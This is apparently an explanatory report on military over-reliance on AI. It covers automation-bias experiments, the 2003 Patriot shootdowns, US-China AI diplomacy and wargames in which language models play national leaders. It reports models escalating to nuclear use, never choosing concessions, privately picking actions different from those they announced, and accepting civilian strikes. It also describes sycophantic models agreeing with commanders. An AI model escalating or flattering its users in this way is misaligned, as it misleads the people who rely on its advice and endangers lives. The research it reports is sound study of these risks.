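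Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's by looking at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds per picture. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

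Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 people and found that those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. But the sample included few real experts, as only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

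In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets who took the test with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The study measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. The two groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

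The first pair of figures understates how often people follow a machine that is wrong, because the total includes trials in which it was right. For trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. If people in a headquarters behaved as they did in the test, cadets would approve about 8 of every 100 wrong recommendations and civilians about 18.

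The 44 per cent figure, by contrast, probably overstates aversion. The study counts a cadet as averse whenever the AI gave correct advice and the cadet did not switch. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice. If they did as well in the easy rounds, the AI had only about 60 chances to correct a cadet's mistake, and the cadets turned down about half of them. By this rough estimate, aversion was still common, and more common per opportunity than automation bias.

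The study doesn't show why the cadets did better. One possible reason is that they were better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. But cadets differ from civilians in ways the survey did not measure, such as how seriously they take an exercise about enemy aircraft. The researchers think military and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

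Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser, switching answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was called "extensively" tested and 4.6 per cent when it was said to be still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust. In ordinary life it would be, but in the experiment the description had no connection to accuracy, because the researchers had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random. The cadets gave extra weight to an assurance that someone else had tested the adviser, and the commanders who received the report on the Chinese ship may have done much the same.

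### Would the results hold in combat?

The experiment resembles combat in being rushed and uncertain, but in little else. A cadet's mistake had no consequences, and no superior officer was waiting for the answer. The session took about 12 minutes, too short to reproduce the fatigue of a long night shift. The experiment also could not test for errors of omission, because the machine always gave advice when respondents could change their answers.

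Two features of the test may have kept automation bias artificially low. First, about half the advice was wrong. An analyst who has seen a tool give 500 good answers in a row has a much stronger habit of trusting it than someone who started using it ten minutes ago. Second, each respondent had to answer before seeing the machine's answer. Maven's users see the yellow box first, and the analyst who asked about the ship's cargo may have had no opinion about it until reading the chatbot's answer.

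Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. That and the cadets' results could both be true, because the researchers compared cadets with civilians of the same age and did not test older officers. Matching a tail shape to a picture is also a different skill from doubting a fluent paragraph about nuclear components. The study gives good reason to doubt that military people are unusually gullible about machines, but it doesn't show that a tired staff would catch a chatbot's mistake in a war.

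### The Patriot batteries of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Britain's board of inquiry into the first incident found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply, probably because that equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

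The inquiry found several causes besides the crew's trust in the display. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on weapons used worldwide and were far too broad for Iraq. The battery had poor communications and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms.

A panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later reached a similar conclusion about the whole system. It found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If one friendly flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, the crews would have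 faced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

Individual psychology therefore explains only part of the crew's decision. They did what the Army had taught them to do, under a threat that gave them little time to do anything else. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET study that Kahn wrote with two colleagues, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, the combat system on its warships. Both systems can fire automatically, but the Navy's practice is to keep people more closely in control. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, so closer human control does not always prevent mistaken shootdowns.

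An institution can also choose to accept errors that look like an operator's carelessness. Early reports on Israel's Lavender system said that officers spent only seconds approving each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, better training for the officers would have changed little, because they were following a rule their commanders had set.

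### Training and warnings

An obvious lesson of the Patriot inquiry is that people should practise with false alarms. A crew whose software has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile in an exercise has some idea of what that error looks like. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training works. Kahn argues that militaries could do this better than private companies, because they control how their people train, which tools they may use and how those tools are tested.

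Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey is a reason for caution about short courses. If people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to trust it too much, an hour's introduction could make a wary beginner overconfident. Well over a million Pentagon personnel have started using commercial AI within a few months, so many of them may now be overconfident beginners.

Software can display its uncertainty, such as by showing "62 per cent" beside a label. This helps if the number is right, but a classifier can give a wrong label a high score when the object is unfamiliar, and the display then gives people false reassurance. For a chatbot, showing the line of the manifest that supports the answer beside it would be more useful than showing a percentage. The review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and her co-authors cite found that the best designs get users to think critically and verify the output.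 A program could do this by asking analysts for their judgement before showing its output, as the aircraft experiment did.

A third option is to label intelligence that AI helped to produce. In the ship episode, a label might have prompted the check hours earlier, since officials discovered the chatbot's role at the same time as they looked harder at the report. But most reports will soon carry such a label, and readers will then stop noticing it. West Point cadets also followed AI and human advisers at almost the same rate, 6.5 and 6.1 per cent, which suggests that the word "AI" alone would not make them more careful. They did respond to information about testing, so a more useful label would record what had been checked, such as "chatbot identified the cargo; no analyst has compared this with the manifest".

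### A second pair of eyes

A second check addresses the problem more directly, provided that it is independent. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer let through 20 wrong recommendations. A second reviewer who starts again from the original images, and also catches 80 per cent of errors, reduces these to 4. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's approval and defers to it, the review takes almost no effort but catches only 20 per cent, leaving 16.

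For the Chinese ship, an independent check would have meant giving another analyst the manifest and the intercepts without the chatbot's conclusion, which might have taken an hour. The military can't take an hour to check each of thousands of routine reports, but it can for the few that might lead troops to board a foreign ship, and it could require the check before launching aircraft. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide has no time for such a check, so its safeguards have to be in place beforehand, through tighter criteria in the software and better links to other radars.

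In their letter, the senators go further, asking for standards strong enough to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", especially where it might lead to action against a nuclear-armed adversary. No staff could meet that standard, with or without AI, because some errors survive every check. The senators' more practical complaint is about consistency. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common way to verify their output. An analyst who moves to another command may find that no one there knows of a check that was compulsory in the previous one.

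### Rules that require human judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which does not settle how much checking is enough. To guard against misplaced trust, the directive calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear information about what the system is doing, and requires training and realistic tests.

Kahn defends the flexible wording. She argues that always requiring a person in the loop creates a false sense of security and can do harm where the machine is more reliable than the person, as in the catapult launch. Critics can reply that flexible wording lets a commander call almost anything appropriate. A source familiar with current military policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

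International commitments are more specific about the psychology of relying on AI but have little force. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, urges governments to train personnel to understand the limits of AI systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries, not including China, had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

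The Senate panel's proposals would add to the rules on military AI if they became law. The three senators complain that the administration has meanwhile revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy on AI in national security, and that the Pentagon's AI strategy treats governance as an obstacle to speed.

Most of this effort concerns weapons. A stricter Directive 3000.09 would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because the chatbot was not a weapon and people made every decision that followed, from sending out the report to launching aircraft.

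## Could AI-assisted planning escalate a crisis between the United States and China?

AI-assisted planning could make a crisis between the United States and China more dangerous, but nobody yet knows by how much. The worry is inadvertent escalation, in which one side makes a conflict more violent or widens it without meaning to. In 2026, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese merchant ship because of a chatbot's mistake, but they stopped in time, so most of the evidence comes from reasoning about how crises work and from games in which language models play national leaders.

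AI could escalate a crisis by raising a false warning of attack, shortening the time leaders have to think, or recommending force too readily. A military could also come to depend on AI so heavily that its commanders attack first for fear of losing it.

A crisis could begin with China announcing customs inspections for every ship bound for Taiwan and the US president ordering the navy to escort merchant ships through. In this scenario, neither government wants a war. American destroyers enter the strait, Chinese missile units on the coast prepare in case fighting starts, and military staffs on both sides use AI to watch each other and draft plans.

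### False warnings

On the tenth day, Chinese commanders fear an American strike on their missile launchers, so they move them from their bases into the hills. American software detects the movement and a change in radio traffic, and reports that China is probably about to attack. The report is wrong about the reason for the movement, because a unit that scatters to survive an attack looks much like one preparing to launch.

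In a long crisis, a false warning becomes likely even if the software is good. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of raising one on any given day, the chance of at least one in 60 days is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If both countries have such a system, the chance of at least one false warning is about 70 per cent. These figures treat each day as independent, which makes the software seem more reliable than it is, since tense days produce more of the movements that trigger false warnings.

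The two systems could also trigger each other, creating a security dilemma that unfolds in hours instead of years. For example, American commanders might respond to the warning by sending bombers to Guam. Chinese software would then flag the bombers, more launchers would leave their bases, and the original warning would seem to have been right.

Warning systems produced false alarms long before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and reported a false alarm. If a program combined dozens of sources into a plausible but wrong account of Chinese intentions, that account would be harder to doubt than the warning Petrov received.

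### Less time to think

Before AI, the American headquarters might have needed a day to plan a strike on the launchers. During that day the launchers might have gone back to base, or an ambassador might have asked what they were doing. With AI the plan is ready in an hour, and the president could approve it soon after the warning. People may not notice that the delay is gone, because nobody designed it as a safeguard.

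Delay mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On the first day, most of President Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike on the Soviet missiles. After several days of argument, he chose a naval blockade. The recorded meetings of his advisers run to 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

Leaders can take their time even when a plan is ready quickly, and Kennedy could have set aside an hour-old plan. The pressure to decide quickly comes from believing that the launchers will soon fire or disappear. AI also changes little for a destroyer captain facing an incoming missile, who already has only a minute or two to respond. It matters more for strikes that leaders would otherwise have discussed for a day or a week.

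### Attacking before the system goes dark

An American force that plans with AI depends on the data centres that run the models and on the links between sensors, headquarters and weapons, which PLA writers want to cut. An American commander who expects to lose them in the first hour of a war has a reason to act while they still work. A Chinese commander who relied on AI would have the same reason.

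A simple calculation shows what affects the temptation to attack first. Let *W* be the harm from a war that a commander fights with his system working, *L* the greater harm from a war he fights after losing the system, and *p* the chance that the enemy will attack if he waits. Attacking now results in harm *W*, while waiting results in *pL* on average because there may be no war. Attacking first looks better when *p* is greater than *W*/*L*.

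If *W* is 60 and *L* is 100, the commander would attack only if he thought an enemy attack at least 60 per cent likely. If AI then makes his force much more effective, so that *W* falls to 40, but the force is still as helpless without it, so that *L* stays at 100, the threshold drops to 40 per cent. If *W* instead stays at 60 and his staff practises working without the software until *L* falls to 70, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent. Practice with maps and spreadsheets would therefore make the crisis safer and help the force to survive a failure of the software.

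The calculation leaves out a lot, including allies, who may refuse to help the side that started the war. It also assumes that attacking first saves the system, which it may not, because the enemy would fire back. But it shows how each side's fear can increase the other's. Each commander knows that the other faces the same calculation, so each raises his estimate of *p*, which brings both nearer to the threshold. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1960. No experiment has tested whether AI makes it worse.

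### Advice that favours force

Even with accurate intelligence and plenty of time, the software might give aggressive advice. For example, an American planner might ask for ways to keep the strait open and receive ten options, eight of which involve strikes. The commander might then choose the mildest strike and believe he had been moderate. A staff working without the software might have included a slower convoy or a call to Beijing among the options.

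Researchers have studied this danger more than the others, mainly by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models: GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, which the researchers scored from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear strike. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe this design, which they later reused, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*.

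The games began in a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination of model and situation ten times, for a total of 150 games. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated the conflict over the course of a game. The models also tended to build up their arms, and their jumps in violence were unpredictable. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the worst. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models might have absorbed a bias from writing on international relations, which deals more with how conflicts escalate than with how they de-escalate.

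To compare language models with people, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional US-China crisis to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to models that simulated such teams. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Lamparth and colleagues were more guarded, because they also found considerable agreement between people and models at a general level, with differences in particular actions. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious fault in a tool for predicting how a particular Chinese general will react.

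The risk of escalation also depends on which model is used and which country it plays. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues, who put 400 scenarios to seven models and collected 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. A small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, and an American staff would naturally give them the American role.

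### Payne's nuclear games

Payne, who works at King's College London, tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower against a rival. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Only some scenarios had a deadline.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action, and secretly chose the action it would actually take, which could be the same one. It picked from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

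Both sides made nuclear threats or put nuclear forces on alert in 95 per cent of the games. That figure covers signalling, which involves no actual use of a weapon. Counting both sides of the game against itself, each model acted as leader 14 times, and Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
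|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. The columns appear to count the highest level a model reached, so a model that went straight to a strategic threat would also be counted in the tactical column. In the last column, only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the program's accident rule raised an already extreme choice to that level.

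Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, just before time ran out, ordered a large nuclear campaign that it described as "controlled". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one. Still, the result suggests that telling a planning tool the launchers will fire within the hour could make it more likely to recommend escalation.

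The most worrying finding may be that no model chose a concession in any game, although eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a small gesture to complete surrender. The closest they came was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of the choices. Many real crises end with concessions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. If a planning tool never proposes such a trade, the list of options given to a commander could omit it.

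### Can a better prompt fix it?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over these experiments is premature. They repeated Rivera's game from the neutral start with one small model, Mistral-7B, which has little safety training. They tried two kinds of change that any user could make: lowering the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times.

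| Version of the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | – | 8% |
| Model told to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

In the original version, the eight countries took a total of about six nuclear actions across the ten games. They took none when the instructions told the model to think about de-escalation. Asking the model directly for the desired behaviour worked much better than summarising the research for it, which had little effect.

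This is good evidence that aggression is not a fixed property of a language model, but weaker evidence that the problem is solved, because the conflict still grew during the 14 days in every version, though by less. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they tested one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. In the Taiwan crisis, a tool that always advised the convoy to turn back would have an excellent escalation score but would let Beijing's blockade succeed.

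If 50 words of instructions can make a model's recommendations less escalatory, a different 50 can presumably make them more so. A planner who writes "assume China will attack" or "we must not look weak" shapes the options before any commander sees them. The wording is therefore a policy decision, and the officer who makes it may be quite junior.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) presents a benchmark for a different kind of aggression, the readiness to harm civilians. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions of the world. All three models broke the legal rule against targeting civilian objects, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' average score for tolerance of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7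 in the late turns, an increase that military staff would miss if they tested a tool only on the opening day of a crisis.

### From a game to a real headquarters

These games differ greatly from a military staff asking AI for advice. In most of them, the model plays the national leader and chooses from a menu of actions, with no colleagues and no voters, allies or soldiers who would suffer from a bad choice. Payne's games also had winners. A model that threatens nuclear war to win a game would not necessarily recommend the same to an admiral who asked for three ways to protect a convoy.

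Role-play may distort the results further. Language models learn from human writing, and stories about nuclear crises tend to escalate because a quick resolution would be dull. A model cast as the leader of a declining superpower may be continuing such a story. It might produce less escalatory answers if asked for an ordinary staff paper. But militaries also want to use these models in wargames. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project was meant to test plans in simulated wars, where the model would play much the same role as it did in Payne's study.

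People in a headquarters would also read the advice before acting on it. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment rejected most of the machine's wrong advice, which suggests that staff would reject most bad recommendations too. But the cadets could check the advice by looking at a picture of the aircraft, while a commander judging whether striking the launchers will make China back down has less evidence with which to correct the machine.

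Newer models have replaced all those tested in these studies, even Payne's, and they may behave differently. But the models Payne tested, which were about two years newer than Rivera's and much more capable, still tended to escalate. It is therefore unwise to expect the next generation to be peaceful by default, although the two games differ too much to compare directly how aggressive the models were.

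Lamparth's experiment compared people to machines, but a military needs to compare people who have an AI planning tool to people who don't. A better test would be to give the same Taiwan crisis to many teams of real staff officers, half of them with the tool, and see which group escalated more.

### How AI could calm a crisis

The same tools could also help prevent a war. When the launchers leave their bases, software could compare the movement with every Chinese exercise of the past ten years and find that the units had scattered the same way each time American ships came near. It could detect that the vehicles carrying spare missiles had stayed behind. Before the bombers took off for Guam, it could show the staff how the flight would look from Beijing.

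Better information gave American leaders more time during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Photographs from American spy planes showed that the Soviet missile sites in Cuba were still under construction, so Kennedy's advisers knew they had a few days to debate what to do. Without the photographs, they might not have found out about the missiles until the missiles were ready to fire.

Faster planning can also give a leader more options. If a staff has time to prepare only a plan for a large strike, the president has to choose between that strike and nothing. A tool that drafts twenty plans might offer something in between, provided that the staff asks for peaceful options. Elbaum and Panter add that models can work through far more documents than people can, and without emotion. They also see a drawback in that lack of emotion, because ending a crisis often requires a leader to imagine the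 opponent's fear.

Whether AI calms or worsens the Taiwan crisis depends partly on what each side hides. Software can reassure an American staff only if it can detect signs that China is not about to attack. Chinese commanders hide their launchers to protect them, which also hides those signs. The argument that AI would calm the crisis is therefore strongest for forces that are hard to conceal, such as large ships, and weakest for mobile missiles, which leaders would fear most.

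### What Chinese writers fear

Chinese specialists share many of these worries. Many of those whose journal articles Bresnick studied feared that untrustworthy AI could escalate a war. They were writing in Chinese for colleagues, so their concern is unlikely to be propaganda for foreigners. Yuan Yun and colleagues suggest a similar concern by making an exception for politically sensitive actions, which people would command directly.

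Others have written for an international audience. In 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister based at Tsinghua University, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who then led the Brookings Institution, called on the two countries to discuss limits on military AI. In 2026 Feng argued in the state-run Global Times that the false report about the Chinese ship showed an urgent need for cooperation. The article also served Beijing's interests by dwelling on an American mistake. Chinese newspapers have given less attention to mistakes by the PLA's own software.

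Concern among scholars does not necessarily lead diplomats to cooperate. When officials from the two governments met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American concern about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four people who were there. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

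### The 2024 nuclear statement

Meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that final decision. The Los Angeles Times describes it much more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would also rule out uses such as analysing satellite data for signs of a missile launch.

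The statement still allows AI to be used in almost every step that could go wrong in the Taiwan crisis. Software could raise the false warning, rank the launchers as targets and draft the order, and a president's approval of the nuclear strike would still count as human control under the statement. The statement doesn't cover conventional strikes at all. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American attack on their launchers with conventional bombs could look to Beijing like an attack on its nuclear forces.

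The statement still has some value because it was the first limit on military AI that the two leaders had agreed on, and because it gives officers in both countries something to cite if a colleague proposes an automatic nuclear response. But neither side can inspect the other's software to check whether it is complying.

### The incident channel and what followed

Talks stalled after Trump returned to office in 2025, because his administration showed little interest in them. They revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems. The first dialogue took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, economic officials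 with no military command, led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, though neither announcement defines an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

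Most experts who have described how the channel might work have civilian accidents in mind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or computers in the other country without permission. Each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, and says anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

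A mistaken intelligence report fits neither of Sisson's categories. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot did not break into any system or attack anyone. To use the channel, American officials would have had to tell Beijing that they had been intercepting signals about a Chinese vessel and had misread them, which they would have been very reluctant to do. They would also have had to know that AI was to blame, and they learned that only at the last moment.

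The channel could be more useful after an accident that both sides can see. If an American drone fired on a Chinese patrol boat because of a software fault, Washington could say so within minutes. Payne's games included this kind of accident but gave the players no private way to explain it. Even with a channel, Beijing would have to take the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

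Progress since September has consisted mostly of statements. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control.

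The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to ordinary warfare. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control of AI in general and not to any limit on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

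Nobody has explained what "involved" means. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. "Major" is just as unclear, and a clash between two patrol boats could start a war without counting as a major operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

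Even a precise and well-monitored agreement requiring human control would not prevent the Taiwan crisis from escalating, because a person already gives the order at every stage, whether to move the bombers, approve the hour-old plan, pick the mildest strike on the list, or attack before the satellites fail. An agreement that addressed these dangers would have to cover what happens before the order. For example, the two militaries could tell each other in advance what a defensive dispersal looks like, or promise not to attack each other's early-warning systems.

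The diplomats had arranged to meet again on 27 November, United Daily News reported. Sam Bresnick told VOA that the most realistic short-term aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants more than that. He told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions people must make. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries would have to help write those scenarios, but so far trade officials have run the talks.

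## Is the Chinese military more or less exposed to over-reliance?

The PLA is probably less exposed than the US military today, because it seems to have much less AI in its headquarters. It could become more exposed than the US military if it fields the tools it has been ordering, because Chinese officers have less combat experience to check a plan against. They also have strong reasons to send false reports up the chain, and those reports would be entered into planning software as fact. Public evidence of how much AI the PLA uses now is incomplete. The possible reversal is mostly inference, since no outsider has published an account of a PLA staff using these tools under pressure.

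### What *PLA Daily* tells officers

Chinese officers have read for years that AI must not replace them. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, often repeats the point. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, searched the full text of more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to pick out about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He then searched those for combinations of words and nearby phrases that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. He found 45 articles with such wording in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

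The paper was also publishing far more about AI by then. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 a year, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Statements of the commander's authority rose 3.4-fold, only slightly faster than the articles linking AI to command. The editors kept repeating the message as coverage grew, so the increase is weaker evidence of growing worry than it first appears.

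The usual argument is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Articles that make the case in terms of commanders and battlefields outnumber those that refer to party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against reading too much into that ratio, because professional and party authority are not separate in the PLA, and an officer who defends the commander's role may also be defending his profession against political interference.

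A keyword count can't be used to distinguish a careful argument from a stock phrase. It also doesn't show what officers believe, since nothing appears in the paper without official approval. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the institution's authorised position, and they are good evidence of that. They provide very little evidence of practice, since a commander can make the final decision without checking the plan.

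### When the software agrees with the commander

On 9 June 2026 *PLA Daily* ran an article on a more specific danger, AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, quotes it as calling the problem a "severe threat" as the military relies more on automated systems. The *PLA Daily* article attributes sycophancy to how developers train models and the human feedback they use. People tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

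Automation bias leads people to defer to software. Sycophantic software instead agrees with its user, who then mistakes the agreement for a second opinion. Suppose a colonel thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a beach is lightly defended. If an independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with him, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. If a chatbot agrees but would have done so whether or not he was right, the chance is still 60 per cent, though he may feel as confident as if the adviser had agreed.

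AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian summary that draws on the Times of India, lists the remedies that the *PLA Daily* article proposed. A military should test whether a model sticks to the facts under pressure before fielding it. Systems that support command or intelligence should have to show their main assumptions, the evidence against their conclusions and the alternatives. The article also recommends checking answers with several models and testing plans in wargames against an opponent.

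Comparing several models would provide only a limited check, because developers train most of them in similar ways and they may all favor an officer's existing view. Requiring evidence against the conclusion is more promising. Testers could also ask a model the same question twice, once as an officer who expects a beach to be empty and once as an officer who expects a trap, and see whether the assessment changes.

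None of this is unique to China, since American staffs use models trained in much the same way. But it matters more in a headquarters where the human staff also hesitate to contradict the commander.

### Do Chinese experts overlook the risks?

Two American studies seem to disagree about how openly Chinese specialists discuss the dangers of military AI. Bresnick found many of them worried that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), found possible blind spots in the PLA's thinking, with little attention to escalation, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, political instability or AI that escapes human control.

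The two studies agree on technical flaws, though. The PLA writers in the RAND study complain of scarce data and of commanders who know too little about AI. They also discuss models' tendency to invent facts and the risk of "information cocoons", in which a user sees only what the software presents. Some worry about errors so unlike human ones that nobody would think to look for them. Two of the writers expect AI to change the fog of war without removing it.

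The real disagreement is about escalation, and the samples could explain much of it.

| | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 to 2022 | January 2024 to July 2025 |
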